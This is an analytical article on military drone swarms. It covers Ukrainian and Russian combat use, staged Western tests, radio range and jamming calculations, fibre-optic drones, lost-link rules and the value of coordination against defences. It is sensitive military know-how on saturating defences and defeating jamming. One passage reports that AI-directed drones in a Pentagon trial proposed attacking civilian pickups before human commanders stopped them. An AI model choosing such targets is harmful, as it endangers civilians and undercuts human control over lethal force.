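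A person chooses what to attack, and the drones work out how to share the job. The Decoder reports that they usually work in groups of three to eight, and that if one drone fails, the others take over its task. It also reports that the software cuts the crew for a strike from nine people to three: a planner, a navigator and a pilot. In the smallest groups, that is still one person per drone. Swarmer wants to go further, and Ukraine's Arms Monitor titled its interview with the company *Our Goal Is to Replace All UAV Operators*.

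Drones using Pasika, a system from the Ukrainian company Sine Engineering, make fewer decisions themselves. They find their own way to an area and circle there, communicating by radio, until an operator identifies targets and orders them to strike. In the Economist article carried by The Straits Times, a Ukrainian National Guard operator says that Pasika has been highly effective at stopping massed Russian assaults that might have moved too fast for individual drones. He uses the system rather than selling it, but he gave no figures for how many drones took part or how many hit their targets.

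In July 2026, Colonel Ivan Pavlenko, Ukraine's head of electronic and cyber warfare, told the defence publisher Janes that swarming software "is not combat proven yet", as Rozouvan reported in *Still significant limits on UAV swarms*. He meant AI software that coordinates several drones in a strike without an operator. Swarmer's system doesn't meet that definition because a person orders each strike, so its hundred or more missions don't contradict his statement.

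Pavlenko also said that Russia had not achieved swarming, which is harder to reconcile with the V2U. He may doubt that the V2Us coordinate, or he may think a queue of drones with painted wings is too simple to count, since he said that swarming requires complex AI.

Robert Tollast of the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI) similarly writes in *The UK's Defence Investment Plan Has a Lethal Drone Swarm Vision* (2026) that neither side has used swarms on a meaningful scale in Ukraine. He thinks "single operator, multi-platform" describes current technology better, because the main advance is that one person can direct several machines. That person is a central controller, even if each drone flies itself.

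Larger attacks have involved less coordination, or none that outsiders can confirm. In Operation Spiderweb in 2025, Ukraine sent 117 partly autonomous drones against Russian bombers. RUSI calls the attack "swarm-like", but gives no evidence that the drones adjusted to one another. On 13 March 2026, Russian military commentators described Ukrainian strikes with 300 to 400 drones on a narrow front. The Straits Times suggests that swarms may have been used, but the number of drones alone isn't enough to confirm that.

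Russia's long-range raids are also easy to misread. In May 2026, the Ukrainian military expert Anatolii Khrapchynskyi said that mesh networks, in which drones relay each other's messages, now let Russian drones change their routes during an attack (RBC-Ukraine, *Expert reveals Russia's new 'smart' drone swarm tactics in attacks*, 2026). Pavlenko agrees that some of the drones carry mesh radios but says that Russia uses them for command and control and that these raids are not swarms. A mesh network can carry orders from a central controller as easily as bids between drones, so the presence of the radios doesn't show which method Russia is using. Pavlenko also told Rozouvan that when Russia launches hundreds of drones at once, they arrive at different times after flying 200 km. A well-coordinated group should be able to correct that.

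### What staged tests have shown

Some staged tests have used many more drones than the groups in combat. Researchers at the US Naval Postgraduate School controlled 50 drones from one ground station in 2015, and in late 2016 the US military launched about 100 small Perdix drones from the air, according to RUSI. A 2007 study had predicted that one could reliably control no more than five vehicles, even with perfect autonomous systems. The limit has clearly risen, but no enemy was trying to shoot down the drones or disrupt their links in these tests.

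Recent British tests have been smaller but closer to military use. In 2021, Britain flew 20 drones of five types together and made 220 flights over two weeks, Airforce Technology reported. On 28 April 2026, a group led by Applied Intuition UK demonstrated eight quadcopters in Wales. One operator is supposed to supervise all the drones, but in the demonstration each had its own human pilot as a safety measure, according to Janes' *Applied Intuition UK progresses UAV swarming effort to boost British combat mass* (2026). In real operations, AI would control the swarm and people would decide on any use of lethal force.

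British soldiers have since taken over a test system of eight drones and completed eight weeks of experiments with it, according to a September 2026 release from Dstl, Britain's defence science laboratory. The release describes reconnaissance as a main use. In June, Australian, American and British soldiers programmed swarms to pick out targets in woodland on Salisbury Plain, according to the Australian Department of Defence's *AUKUS partners test drone swarm tactics* (2026). Soldiers' trials are better evidence than a company's demonstration because the users have to make the system work themselves, but neither organisation gave a success rate.

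Auterion's demonstration in Maryland looked more like a swarm attack. Five quadcopters took off, formed a V, flew at a tank about 200 metres away and hit its side one after another with chalk charges. The drones could hold their targets and correct their own flight, but the operator had assigned each one its own part of the tank, according to RTVI, a Russian-language broadcaster that relayed Bloomberg's August 2026 report. In the terms of the three-drone example, this was a central assignment.

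Auterion has also taken part in the Pentagon's Swarm Forge programme, where its drones hit three inflatable tanks in a coordinated attack at a National Guard base in Florida. *DOW CDAO Selects 25 Companies for Crucible 2 Swarm Forge Initiative* (Jamison, 2026) reports that the programme chose 25 companies from 133 applications for its June 2026 event, while RTVI reports that 27 companies are in the programme. In that round, drones proposed attacking civilian pickups and human commanders stopped them. Auterion was due to take part in another round in September.

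One of the 25 companies, Scout AI, arranges language models in a hierarchy, with a large model turning a commander's order into instructions for smaller models on the vehicles. The Pentagon has set up a contest for software that turns spoken commands into instructions for groups of drones, and it plans to add swarming software to LUCAS, its low-cost one-way attack drone. Neither is evidence that the drones can coordinate. Chinese demonstrations have shown larger groups flying together, but viewers can't tell from footage whether the drones adjust to one another. RUSI notes that some visions of Chinese swarms attacking Taiwan are based on light shows that people programmed in advance.

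| | Setting | Drones | What people decided |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaza, 2021 | Combat | Unclear | Unclear |
| Swarmer | Combat | Usually 3, reportedly up to 8 | Search area and each strike |
| Pasika | Combat | Unclear | Targets and when to strike |
| V2U | Combat | 2 to 7 | Probably only the area and kinds of target |
| Applied Intuition UK | Staged test | 8 | Mission, with a safety pilot for each drone |
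| Auterion in Maryland | Staged test | 5 | Target and each drone's aim point |
| LUCAS swarming software | Announcement | None yet | Not yet known |

### How far away are thousands?

The largest groups of drones that have coordinated in combat had about eight drones, so a swarm of a thousand would be about 125 times as large. *Drone Swarms Go to War* reports that Swarmer has tested 25 drones, was preparing to test 100 in 2025, and designed its software to manage up to 690. The figure of 690 is the software's intended capacity rather than a test result.

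Scharre reported that by 2015, researchers at Harvard had built a swarm of more than a thousand robots that could arrange themselves into simple formations in a laboratory. But these were very simple machines on the ground, and they didn't have to avoid crashing at speed, find targets or cope with an enemy who was destroying them.

Guy Hennings Haahr of Applied Intuition UK told Janes that a swarm should be able to include any number of drones. A test with eight drones and eight safety pilots can't show whether he is right. According to The Straits Times, Ukrainian analysts expect mature swarms of tens of drones to take another two or three years, mainly because the mesh networks that connect the drones are hard to expand.

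In the simple auction, traffic can grow quickly as drones are added. At worst, 25 drones need 325 broadcasts to divide 25 tasks, while 690 drones need 238,395 to divide 690. With a hierarchy, in which 23 squad leaders first divided the areas and each then held an auction within a squad of 30, the maximum would fall to 10,971. But losing one leader could leave the other 29 drones in its squad without a task.

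## How do line of sight and jamming limit a swarm?

Auctions between drones and orders from a central controller both fail if the radio messages don't arrive. Whether they arrive depends on how far apart the antennas are, what stands between them and how much noise reaches the receiver. These limits affect some forms of coordination much more than others.

### How far a radio link can reach

Most drone radios use frequencies that travel almost in straight lines, so they need line of sight, an unobstructed path between the two antennas. Over smooth ground, the curve of the Earth sets the limit. An antenna at height h has its horizon at a distance of √(2Rh), where R is the Earth's radius. That comes to about 3.57√h km, with h in metres. In normal weather the atmosphere bends radio waves slightly downwards, which stretches the distance by about 15 per cent to 4.12√h. Two antennas can just reach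 each other when their horizons meet, so the greatest distance between them is:

d ≈ 4.12 × (√h₁ + √h₂)

An antenna on a 10-metre mast can reach a drone flying at 100 metres from up to about 54 km away. If the antenna is only 2 metres above the ground and the drone is flying at 10 metres, the range falls to about 19 km. Two drones flying at 100 metres can stay in line of sight up to 82 km apart, so drones in the same group are unlikely to drop below each other's horizon.

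Hills and buildings cut these distances sharply. If a 30-metre hill stands halfway between an operator with a 2-metre antenna and a drone 10 km away, the drone has to stay above about 60 metres to remain in sight. At that height the signal is still weakened, because radio waves need clear space around the direct path. At 2.4 GHz, a common drone frequency, that space extends about 18 metres in every direction at the middle of a 10 km link.

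A drone that attacks a vehicle has to come down to the vehicle's height, which is when the pilot most needs the video. Over flat ground, a drone 1 metre up stays above the operator's horizon out to about 10 km, but a hedge or a wall can break the link much sooner. This is one reason armies want terminal guidance even where nobody is jamming.

### Relays, mesh networks and satellites

A high-flying drone can relay messages between an operator and drones the operator can't reach directly. From 1,000 metres up, a relay can link to an antenna 2 metres above the ground about 136 km away and to a drone at 10 metres about 143 km away. *A Classification of Heterogeneity in Uncrewed Vehicle Swarms* (Joshi, Chu and colleagues, 2026) describes a simulation in which three quadcopters survey a city at low altitude while a winged drone above the rooftops handles their communications. But flying high also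 exposes a relay to radar and jammers over a wide area. If it is the only relay, shooting it down cuts off all the drones below.

Drones in a mesh network can relay messages around a hill, with several short links replacing one long one. Euromaidan Press' *How Russia built a jam-proof drone force*, which draws on an investigation by the Ukrainian analyst known as Tatarigami, reports that an enemy has to jam all the drones in a network to disrupt the mesh radios on Russian long-range attack drones such as the Geran.

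An enemy can cut the drones off from a distant controller by breaking only the links that join the group to the controller, and there may be few of these. If a message has to cross ten links and each works 90 per cent of the time, the message gets through only 35 per cent of the time. A second, completely separate route raises the chance to 58 per cent. A mesh network works best when the drones are close enough together to offer many routes, but drones strung out along a 200 km flight may offer only one.

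Satellites avoid the horizon problem because they are high overhead, but drones that use them depend on the satellites' owner. In February 2026, Starlink, Elon Musk's satellite internet service, disabled thousands of terminals that Russia had smuggled or stolen. Euromaidan Press reports that Russia had been using some of them to control Geran drones, and that the shutdown accelerated its switch to mesh radios. Solar storms can also disrupt satellite links, especially at high latitudes, according to *Agent-Based Anti-Jamming Techniques for UAV Communications in Adversarial Environments*, a 2025 survey by Yang, Cui and colleagues.

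### Why a bigger network gives each drone less

A larger swarm has more radios, but they have to share the airwaves. The best-known analysis of this problem is Gupta and Kumar's *The Capacity of Wireless Networks* (2000). It models *n* radios spread over a fixed area and sharing one channel, with each radio sending data to another chosen at random. Radios too far apart to communicate directly pass their data through others.

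The heart of the argument takes four steps, leaving out constant factors:

1. While a radio is receiving, others nearby have to stay silent. If each radio has range r, a transmission blocks an area proportional to r², so about 1/r² transmissions can happen at once.
2. Each transmission moves its data a distance r. Together they achieve 1/r² × r = 1/r, which means that shorter hops let the network carry more.
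3. The range can't be shorter than the gap between neighbours, which is proportional to 1/√n. The capacity of the whole network therefore grows in proportion to √n.
4. Dividing this among *n* radios gives each a share proportional to 1/√n.

Radios in random positions need a slightly longer range so that none is cut off. Each one's share is then proportional to W/√(n log n), where n is the number of radios and W is the data rate of a single radio. Going from 10 drones to 1,000 would cut each drone's share by a factor of about 17. Gupta and Kumar assumed a perfect schedule and stationary radios, so they thought real networks would do worse. Later researchers found that movement can raise capacity if messages can wait indefinitely, but a drone choosing a target can't wait that long.

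Adding drones that only relay messages does little to increase capacity. By Gupta and Kumar's formula, giving each of 100 drones five times as much capacity would take about 4,500 relays. But radios that exchange data only with near neighbours can keep the same rate however large the network becomes, which favours decentralised coordination.

Sending every drone's video to one controller is harder still, because all the data has to enter the same receiver. Duarte-Melo and Liu (2003) showed in *Data-gathering wireless sensor networks* that each of *n* radios can then send at most W/n. The receiver can pick out only one transmission at a time, so even if it is never idle, the senders have to share its capacity, W. Relays can bring distant drones within reach, but they can't make the receiver take in data faster.

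Suppose the controller's channel carries 20 million bits per second and a usable video stream takes 2 million. Ten drones fill the channel, and with 100, each gets a tenth of the capacity it needs. If onboard AI analyses the video and each drone sends only a 200-byte report every second, 100 drones use less than 1 per cent of the channel. A central controller can therefore direct many more drones if they analyse their own video, but it has to rely on what their software reports.

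More receivers on separate frequencies would ease the problem, if the army has frequencies to spare. Özgür, Lévêque and Tse (2007) also proposed a theoretical way around Gupta and Kumar's limit, in which groups of radios cooperate so closely that each group acts as one large antenna. The network's total capacity can then grow in proportion to the number of radios, as TU Berlin's *Capacity Scaling Laws for Large Networks* explains. This would be difficult for flying drones, because their radios would have to stay synchronized while they move. A 2.4 GHz wave is 12.5 cm long, so two drones separating at 20 metres per second move 160 wavelengths farther apart every second. The method also wouldn't do much to help a controller with a single antenna.

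Outdoor trials are much smaller than the swarms in which these results become severe. *Designing, Deployment and Field Testing of C2Stack for Networked Intelligent Software-Defined UAVs* (2026) describes a network of nine drones at a site of about 200 acres. Transporting the equipment took several days, and the team had to recalibrate the drones on arrival.

### How jamming overwhelms a signal

Radio power spreads out as it travels, so doubling the distance cuts the power that reaches a receiver to a quarter. This applies to the jammer's noise as well as to the signal. In free space and with equal antennas, the ratio between them at the receiver is:

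noise ÷ signal = (jammer power ÷ transmitter power) × (link distance ÷ jammer distance)²

The ratio of noise to signal at a receiver is the jammer's power relative to the transmitter's, multiplied by (link distance ÷ jammer distance)², where both distances are measured to the receiver. A jammer 2 km from a drone might have ten times the power of the radios it is trying to disrupt. If the drone's controller is 10 km away, the drone receives 10 × (10 ÷ 2)² = 250 times as much noise as signal. If a neighbouring drone 100 metres away sends the message instead, the ratio is 10 × (0.1 ÷ 2)² = 0.025, so the drone receives 40 times as much signal as noise.

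| What the drone relies on | Link distance | Jammer distance | Noise compared with signal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Orders from a controller | 10 km | 2 km | 250 times stronger |
| Messages from a neighbour | 100 m | 2 km | 40 times weaker |
| Messages from a neighbour | 100 m | 200 m | 2.5 times stronger |
| Its own camera and computer | No link | Any | No radio signal to jam |

Jamming therefore cuts central control first and local coordination later, but it doesn't affect onboard decisions. In the third row's example, noise exceeds a neighbour's signal once the receiving drone is within about 316 metres of the jammer. Defenders tend to put jammers near whatever they want to protect, so a swarm may coordinate well on the way to a target and then lose contact as it attacks.

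More noise than signal doesn't always end a link. Claude Shannon's formula gives the highest rate at which a channel can carry data without errors:

capacity = bandwidth × log₂(1 + signal ÷ noise)

With a bandwidth of 20 MHz, the link between neighbours could carry up to 107 million bits per second, and the jammed control link up to 115,000, about 930 times less. No real radio reaches these limits, and many would lose the jammed link altogether. But a radio designed to send a few short orders can work through noise that makes video impossible. Swarmer's operators send the group at most one transmission a minute, so they need much less link capacity than a pilot does.

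Combat experience supports the distinction between control and video links. Paul Schwennesen, a military affairs analyst, reports in *Eyewitness to war* that interference with control links hasn't broken Ukraine's small-drone force, which keeps adapting to gaps in Russia's jamming. He considers video a much more serious weakness for both sides because pilots need it to steer. The control receiver is on the drone and the video receiver is with the pilot, so a jammer near the front may block the pilot's orders but not the drone's video, while a jammer near the pilot may do the opposite.

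The formula assumes that the jammer has line of sight to the receiver. A hill that blocks a drone's link to its operator can also shield it from a jammer, but a drone that climbs to recover the link may come into view of several more jammers. The formula also leaves out the advantage a signal gains when the receiving antenna is more sensitive towards a friendly drone than towards the jammer. Yang and colleagues describe other defences, such as switching frequency, hiding a weak signal beneath the background noise and sending messages around a jammed area.

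Drones can also interfere with one another's signals. Moving closer together strengthens the signals between neighbours but puts more transmitters within range of each receiver. Yang and colleagues add that it can be hard to tell this interference from an enemy's jamming. A swarm that responds to both by transmitting more powerfully could make the interference worse.

Under the formula, a link gets easier to jam as the distance between sender and receiver grows, so a central controller can avoid part of the problem by flying with the swarm. If one drone in the group assigns all the tasks, its orders travel hundreds of metres instead of many kilometres. The group is still centralised, so it loses its plan if the enemy shoots that drone down, but the orders become about as hard to jam as messages between neighbouring drones.

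Jamming that cuts every link leaves the drones flying. If they can fly to stored coordinates or find targets themselves, they can still attack en masse, but they can no longer coordinate as a swarm. They may collide or choose the same targets, but the defence still has to stop each one.

### Satellite positioning is a separate weakness

Satellite positioning and radio links use different frequencies and receivers, so a drone can lose one and keep the other. Positioning is usually easier to jam. Navigation satellites orbit about 20,000 km up, and signal strength falls with the square of distance, so a jammer on the ground with the same power, 20 km from the drone, would reach it a million times more strongly. Receivers partly offset this advantage because they can pick out the satellites' known signal patterns beneath a good deal of noise.

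An enemy can also spoof the satellites' signals by sending false ones that imitate them. This can give the drone a wrong position and lead it off course without warning, whereas noise leaves it with no position. Onboard navigation by camera or terrain matching protects against both.

Losing positioning can disrupt a swarm's coordination even when every message arrives. A drone that broadcasts "I am taking the target at these coordinates" doesn't help the others if its coordinates are wrong. Collision avoidance also suffers if the drones rely on the positions they send one another. But a group can detect spoofing in a way that a single drone can't. A simple spoofer makes every receiver in the area calculate the same position, so if two drones report the same coordinates but see that they are 100 metres apart, they can tell that something is wrong.

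### How many drones does jamming stop?

RUSI's *Tactical Developments During the Third Year of the Russo–Ukrainian War*, published in February 2025, reported that 60 to 80 per cent of Ukrainian first-person-view (FPV) drones failed to reach their targets, depending on the pilot's skill and the part of the front. FPVs are small drones that a pilot steers through an onboard camera. Jamming was a major cause of the failures, but the figure also includes drones lost to other causes, such as faults, pilot error and gunfire, so it isn't the share that jamming stopped.

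During the fighting around Bakhmut, a Russian counter-drone unit claimed that 90 per cent of Ukrainian FPV drones there failed to reach their targets, largely because of jamming, and that distance and terrain also blocked their links. The unit had an obvious reason to give a high number, since its job is to stop drones. The claim appeared in the Russian newspaper Izvestia and then in EurAsian Times' *90% Ukrainian FVP Drones 'Fall Prey' To Russian EW Attacks*.

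Around 10 per cent of Ukraine's long-range strike drones reach their targets when they attack sites that Russia has chosen to defend well, according to a newer RUSI study reported in Militarnyi's *Around 10% of Strike Drones Reach Targets After Penetrating Russian Air Defenses*. The estimate comes from interviews with Ukrainian officers. It again combines all causes of failure, including missiles and guns, and doesn't apply to the many Russian sites with little protection.

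None of these figures isolates the effect of jamming, and they cover different drones, defences and years. But they show that an attacker can lose most of its drones without being defeated, since small drones cause most casualties in Ukraine despite failing so often. The armies' purchases are better evidence of how much jamming matters, because both have spent heavily on drones that don't use radio.

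### Fibre-optic drones

A fibre-optic drone unwinds a thin glass cable as it flies. According to Forces News, a British military news service, the cable carries the pilot's commands, high-resolution video and flight data as light. Jammers can't affect the cable, and the drone is harder to detect because it doesn't have to transmit by radio. The pilot doesn't need line of sight either, so the picture can stay clear when the drone drops behind a hill or into a ruined building.

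These drones first made a large difference in Russia's Kursk region, part of which Ukraine occupied from August 2024 until it withdrew in March 2025. Russia used them throughout the occupation to attack supply trucks and personnel carriers. The Atlantic Council, an American think tank, found that a disproportionate share of the fibre-optic strikes in videos posted by Russian war bloggers was in Kursk. Ukraine lost 25 per cent more vehicles than Russia there, which the think tank calls an unprecedented ratio. The drones were probably only part of the cause, because bloggers choose which strikes to publish and Ukraine's troops also depended on exposed supply routes.

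Both armies have since bought fibre-optic drones in huge numbers. Tatarigami estimates that they make up 60 per cent of Russian FPVs in some key sectors. Chinese shipments of optical fibre to Russia grew from 119,000 miles in May 2025 to 328,000 miles in August, according to a Washington Post report cited by Euromaidan Press. Ukraine's army received 374,000 fibre-optic drones through its procurement agency in 2025. Euromaidan Press' *Ukraine has delivered 92% of last year's fiber-optic drone total to Front* (2026) uses defence ministry figures to report that the army had received at least 344,000 more by April 2026, over 92 per cent of the 2025 total.

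Quality has been a problem. In Ukrainska Pravda's *Drone shortages and severed links* (2026), a Ukrainian soldier described a dangerous trip to exchange faulty drones for working ones. According to Euromaidan Press' *China's fiber optics just made Ukraine's drone advantage disappear* (2025), other drones can also cut the fiber-optic cable by flying across it, so most systems had added a radio backup by August 2025. The cable also limits range. The Ukrainian maker Ptashka has shown what it claims is a 50 km spool, but long-range attack drones fly hundreds of kilometres.

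*Russia's Quest to Intensify the Theater-Wide Battlefield Air Interdiction Campaign* (Institute for the Study of War, 2026) describes an unusual use of the cable. Russian "sleeper" drones lie on the ground beside Ukrainian supply roads until their operators activate them when a target approaches. The cable lets the drones wait without a radio signal that might give them away. Fibre-optic drones have also spread to poorer forces, reportedly including the Azawad Liberation Front, an armed group fighting Mali's army.

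Fibre is an exception to the rule that jamming cuts central control first. Each drone has its own cable, so 100 drones could in principle send 100 full video feeds to one command post without sharing a radio channel. But drones that cross paths to swap targets would cut or tangle one another's cables, so fibre is better suited to drones that fly separately than to a group that rearranges itself in flight. Today, fibre mostly links a human pilot to a single drone.

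### What experiments have found

Several studies from 2025 and 2026 used simulations, usually of three or four drones, to test ways for drones to keep coordinating when their links fail. These simulations can show that a method works under certain assumptions, but not that it would work against a real jammer.

One way to protect a swarm's links from jamming is to move the drones and turn their antennas. Silva and Grilo (2025), in *Anti-Jamming based on Beam-Steering Antennas and Intelligent UAV Swarm Behavior*, simulated four drones under heavy jamming. With antennas that transmit in all directions, the average data rate between the drones was 0.89 bits per second. With more directional antennas aimed by software, the average rose to 2,856 bits per second, which is enough for short messages but far too little for video. The slowest connection improved from 0.12 to 129 bits per second.

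To restore their links this way, the drones needed another link that still worked. Silva and Grilo assumed a second, slower channel that the jammer couldn't disrupt. One drone acted as a central controller, using this channel to collect information from the others and send back the plan. The calculation took 29 seconds on a laptop, in which time a drone flying at 20 metres per second would travel almost 600 metres. They left the case where the second channel is also attacked for future work.

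Lourenço and Grilo (2025), in *Anti-Jamming based on Null-Steering Antennas and Intelligent UAV Swarm Behavior*, tried to speed up the decisions. Their four simulated drones had antennas with a blind spot that they could turn towards the jammer. A slow search program found good positions for the drones, and software that learned by trial and error could then adapt in real time with much less computing. Software trained only to copy the search program's solutions struggled when conditions changed. The test was harsh in that the simulated jammer had 100 million times the power of a drone's radio, but the software was given the jammer's location, which real drones would have to work out.

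Another approach is to have each drone predict the messages it misses when links fail. In *Latent Semantic State Estimation for Reliable Swarming of UAVs under Intermittent Connectivity*, Karakasis and Saad (2026) simulated three drones mapping an area divided into 2,500 squares. Each drone kept a compressed memory of what it had seen and received. When it lost contact with all the others, a neural network used this memory to predict the missing message.

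| Condition in the simulation | Area mapped | Average number of collisions |
|---|---|---|
| All links working | 92.4% | 10.3 |
| Links failing 30% of the time, with prediction | 91.0% | 8.7 |
| No links at all | 83.4% | 31.9 |
| No prediction when messages go missing | 70.3% | 54.9 |

With prediction, the drones did about as well as a fully connected group. They had slightly fewer collisions, but the difference means little because results varied widely between runs. Even with no links, the drones mapped most of the area, but they collided about three times as often. They did worst when the software received a row of zeros in place of each missing message, apparently because it treated the zeros as information. How a drone handles missing messages can therefore matter more than whether it has a link.

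Karakasis and Saad made links fail at random, and coverage stayed near 91 per cent even when half the links failed. An enemy's jammer is harder to cope with, since it can block all the links in an area at once and keep them blocked. Each drone's predictions about the others would get worse the longer the jamming lasted, especially if the enemy was also shooting some of them down.

A third approach is to give the drones shared rules before take-off. Schildbach (2025), in *Contingency Model-based Control (CMC) for Communicationless Cooperative Collision Avoidance in Robot Swarms*, proved that robots following a shared set of rules can avoid one another without exchanging messages, and that new robots can join as they go. The paper illustrates this with two numerical examples. The guarantee covers collisions but not other parts of coordination, such as deciding which of two drones should attack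 a target.

Physical experiments also suggest that a small group can coordinate without messages. Silveria and colleagues' three quadcopters, for example, coordinated by knowing their neighbours' positions. Together, these results make it plausible that jamming would degrade a well-designed swarm gradually rather than all at once. They provide little evidence about swarms of hundreds, where one drone's mistake can spread to many others.

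### What a drone does when its link fails

Designers have to decide before launch what a drone will do if it loses contact. The main choices are to return, wait or continue.

Returning home when the link breaks saves the drone and prevents an attack that nobody can supervise. But the drone needs to find its way back, and the enemy may be jamming its satellite positioning as well. Returning also gives the enemy a simple defence, because any jammer that breaks the link sends the drone home. A one-way attack drone that flies back with a live explosive can endanger its own side.

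A drone that loses its link can circle, hover or land until the link recovers. This works for brief interruptions, such as when the drone passes behind a hill. It works badly against a jammer that stays on, because the drone runs down its battery and becomes an easier target.

If the drone takes the third choice and continues, nobody can call it off. It may only hold its course until it leaves the jammed area, as the VGI-9's cruise control does. It may fly on to stored coordinates or finish an attack on a target that a pilot has already marked. Or it may act as an autonomous weapon and choose a target itself.

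In a swarm, these choices affect the other drones. If the drones nearest the jammer turn back while the rest carry on, some targets may have no attacker. The remaining drones can't easily tell what has happened. *Decentralised Drone Swarm Formation under Silent Failures with ACO Pheromone Claims* (2026) points out that a drone sends no final message when it crashes. The paper proposes a method based on ants' scent trails, which fade unless ants renew them. Each drone has to keep renewing its claim to a position, and if it falls silent, the claim fades and another drone can take over.

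This would have solved one problem in the earlier auction, where the other drones still left task 1 to drone A after the enemy had shot A down. Jamming causes the opposite error. If A is alive but can't transmit, its claim still expires, and another drone may fly to the same target. A longer wait before claims expire reduces duplicated attacks but leaves the targets of destroyed drones uncovered for longer. No setting avoids both errors, because the other drones can't tell whether a silent drone is jammed or destroyed.

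An army that expects heavy jamming has a strong reason to choose "continue". If 100 drones attack and jamming cuts off 70, a rule to return leaves only 30 in the attack. If those 70 carry on instead and half of them reach a target, the attack gains 35 hits. The gain depends on how well the drones perform alone, so jamming makes better onboard AI more valuable. Each improvement in that AI then strengthens the case for letting the drones continue.

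How much a drone has to decide depends on where it loses its link to the pilot. If the link breaks in the last 300 metres, the pilot has probably marked the target and the drone only needs terminal guidance. If it breaks 10 km earlier, before anyone has seen the target, the drone can still hit a building at known coordinates. But to attack a truck that may have moved since launch, it has to find the truck and decide to strike without human approval. Fibre, relays and mesh radios let an army delay handing that decision to the drone, but they shorten its range or require more equipment. The further drones have to fly through jamming to reach moving targets, the harder it is for a person to keep making the decision.

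## When does coordination make drones more dangerous than their numbers?

Jamming affects whether drones can coordinate. Coordination is worth paying for only if it helps the attacker more than other uses of the same money, most obviously launching more drones.

### How many drones coordination saves

In the earlier example, ten drones choosing at random among ten parked trucks hit about 6.5 of them, while ten that divide up the trucks hit all ten. If *n* drones choose at random, the average number of trucks hit is:

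10 × (1 − 0.9ⁿ)

Twenty uncoordinated drones hit about 8.8 trucks, and thirty hit about 9.6. An attacker who wants to average 9.9 needs 44. Coordination therefore saves a lot of drones, but an attacker can use more drones instead. If the radios and software more than triple the price of a drone, thirty uncoordinated drones are a better buy than ten coordinated ones, and they have no links to jam.

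This assumes that every drone gets through. When many fail, fewer survive to hit the same truck, so choosing at random wastes less.

| Chance that each drone gets through | Trucks hit by ten drones choosing at random | Trucks hit by ten drones with one truck each | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 6.5 | 10 | 54% |
| 50% | 4.0 | 5 | 25% |
| 10% | 0.96 | 1 | 5% |

The bottom row is close to RUSI's estimate for Ukrainian long-range drones attacking well-defended Russian sites. Dividing up the targets hardly matters against defences that strong. Even in the top row, planners can get the whole gain by dividing up the trucks before launch.

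### Saturation needs good timing

A defence is saturated when more targets arrive at once than it can engage. Suppose a defence can engage eight drones at once and never misses. If twenty drones arrive together, it has to leave twelve alone. If the same twenty arrive one by one, it may stop them all, as long as its ammunition lasts.

Suppose the twenty drones fly at 50 metres per second and the defence has eight guns that reach 1 km. Each drone is in range for 20 seconds, just long enough for one gun to deal with it. If the drones arrive evenly over a minute, only six or seven are in range at any moment, and eight guns are enough. The attacker has to get all twenty there within less than about 50 seconds to saturate the defence, and within about 20 seconds to leave twelve unengaged.

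Arriving at the same time is hard after a long flight. At 50 metres per second, 200 km takes 67 minutes, so a headwind that slows a drone by 1 per cent makes it 40 seconds late. Colonel Pavlenko observed that Russia's drones arrive at different times, and such delays may be part of the reason. Drones can correct for this without communicating if planners give each one an arrival time and it adjusts its speed using its own clock and position. This requires reliable navigation, but it means a massed attack can saturate a defence as well as a swarm can.

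*UAV Swarm Attack* (Balbuena, Casserly et al., 2012), a study from the US Naval Postgraduate School, quantifies the effect, though it predates the drone war in Ukraine. It simulated eight drones attacking a lone American destroyer near a foreign port. Four were Harpies, which circle until they detect a radar and then dive at it. The other four were remote-controlled aircraft built from commercial parts, steered by one team on the shore and then by another on a fishing boat. The attackers timed the launches so that both groups would reach the ship together from different directions. This is a massed attack, despite the study's title, because the scenario doesn't depend on the drones adjusting to one another.

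The ship's main defence was a pair of rapid-firing guns that engaged drones between 750 and 250 metres away. At 250 km/h, the drones crossed that zone in about seven seconds. Over 500 simulated runs, an average of 3.82 of the eight drones hit the ship. With ten drones, the average rose to 5.4.

Just under half of the original eight drones hit the ship, but adding two more produced about 1.6 extra hits. Most additional drones get through once the guns are busy. The team used unclassified placeholder values for weapons and sensors, so this pattern is more informative than the exact number of hits.

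### What only coordination in flight can give

Planners can't respond to what happens after launch. Suppose an attacker sends 100 drones at the ten trucks, and each drone has a 10 per cent chance of surviving the defences. If planners assign ten drones to each truck, each truck has a 0.9¹⁰, or about 35 per cent, chance of escaping, so the attack destroys about 6.5 trucks on average. Two or three drones may survive to attack one truck while none survive to attack another.

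If the survivors can find out which drones are left and divide up the trucks again, they destroy about 8.8 trucks on average. The planned attack would need about 200 drones to do as well, so reacting to losses has about the same effect as doubling the force. This works only if the attacker sends spares, because ten drones for ten trucks leave none to reassign. The survivors also have to communicate after taking losses, which may be close to the target, where jamming tends to be strongest.

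Sharing what one drone sees can increase the damage more. Suppose the ten trucks are parked together in one of ten valleys. Each drone has enough battery to search one valley and then fly to a known target in another, but not to search a second valley. If ten drones search one valley each and can't communicate, only one finds the trucks, and it destroys one of them. If that drone can tell the others where the trucks are, the drones destroy all ten. Without sharing, the attacker would have to send ten drones to every valley, or 100 in total, to do the same.

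The advantage of coordination disappears if each of the ten valleys contains one truck, because ten independent drones can then find and hit all ten trucks. It also shrinks if the attacker can send a scout first and launch the rest after it reports. Sharing information in flight matters most when targets are clustered, hidden and likely to move before a second wave arrives.

Drones can also divide roles. In a Swarmer group, for example, one drone scouts and two carry bombs, so the attacker doesn't have to put the best camera on all three. Joshi and colleagues argue that mixed groups are more resilient, partly because identical drones tend to fail in the same way. They propose measuring resilience as the share of its normal performance that a group keeps after a failure, averaged over all possible failures.

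By that measure, dividing roles can also make a group weaker. Suppose the three drones are a scout and two bombers, and their performance depends on how many bombers have a scout to guide them. Losing either bomber leaves half the performance and losing the scout leaves none, so the average across the three possible losses is one third. If a bomber can take over as scout, the average rises to one half. Three identical drones that each find and attack their own targets would keep two thirds, whichever one the enemy shot down. But if fog blinded the type of camera they all use, all three might fail together, which is the problem Joshi and colleagues have in mind.

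### Do cooperating weapons destroy more?

The most direct comparisons come from three master's theses written at the US Air Force Institute of Technology between 2001 and 2003. The theses simulated small munitions that search an area, recognise vehicles with onboard software and destroy themselves when they attack, much like some of today's one-way drones.

Gillen (2001), in *Cooperative Behavior Schemes for Improving the Effectiveness of Autonomous Wide Area Search*, simulated eight munitions looking for eight targets across about 300 square kilometres. In the cooperative version, a munition that found a target alerted the others, and each decided whether to join the attack or keep searching. Gillen ran each setting 200 times, with warheads that destroyed a target in either 50 or 80 per cent of hits.

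| Warhead and layout | Targets destroyed independently | Targets destroyed with cooperation |
|---|---|---|
| 50%, clustered | 2.70 | 2.81 |
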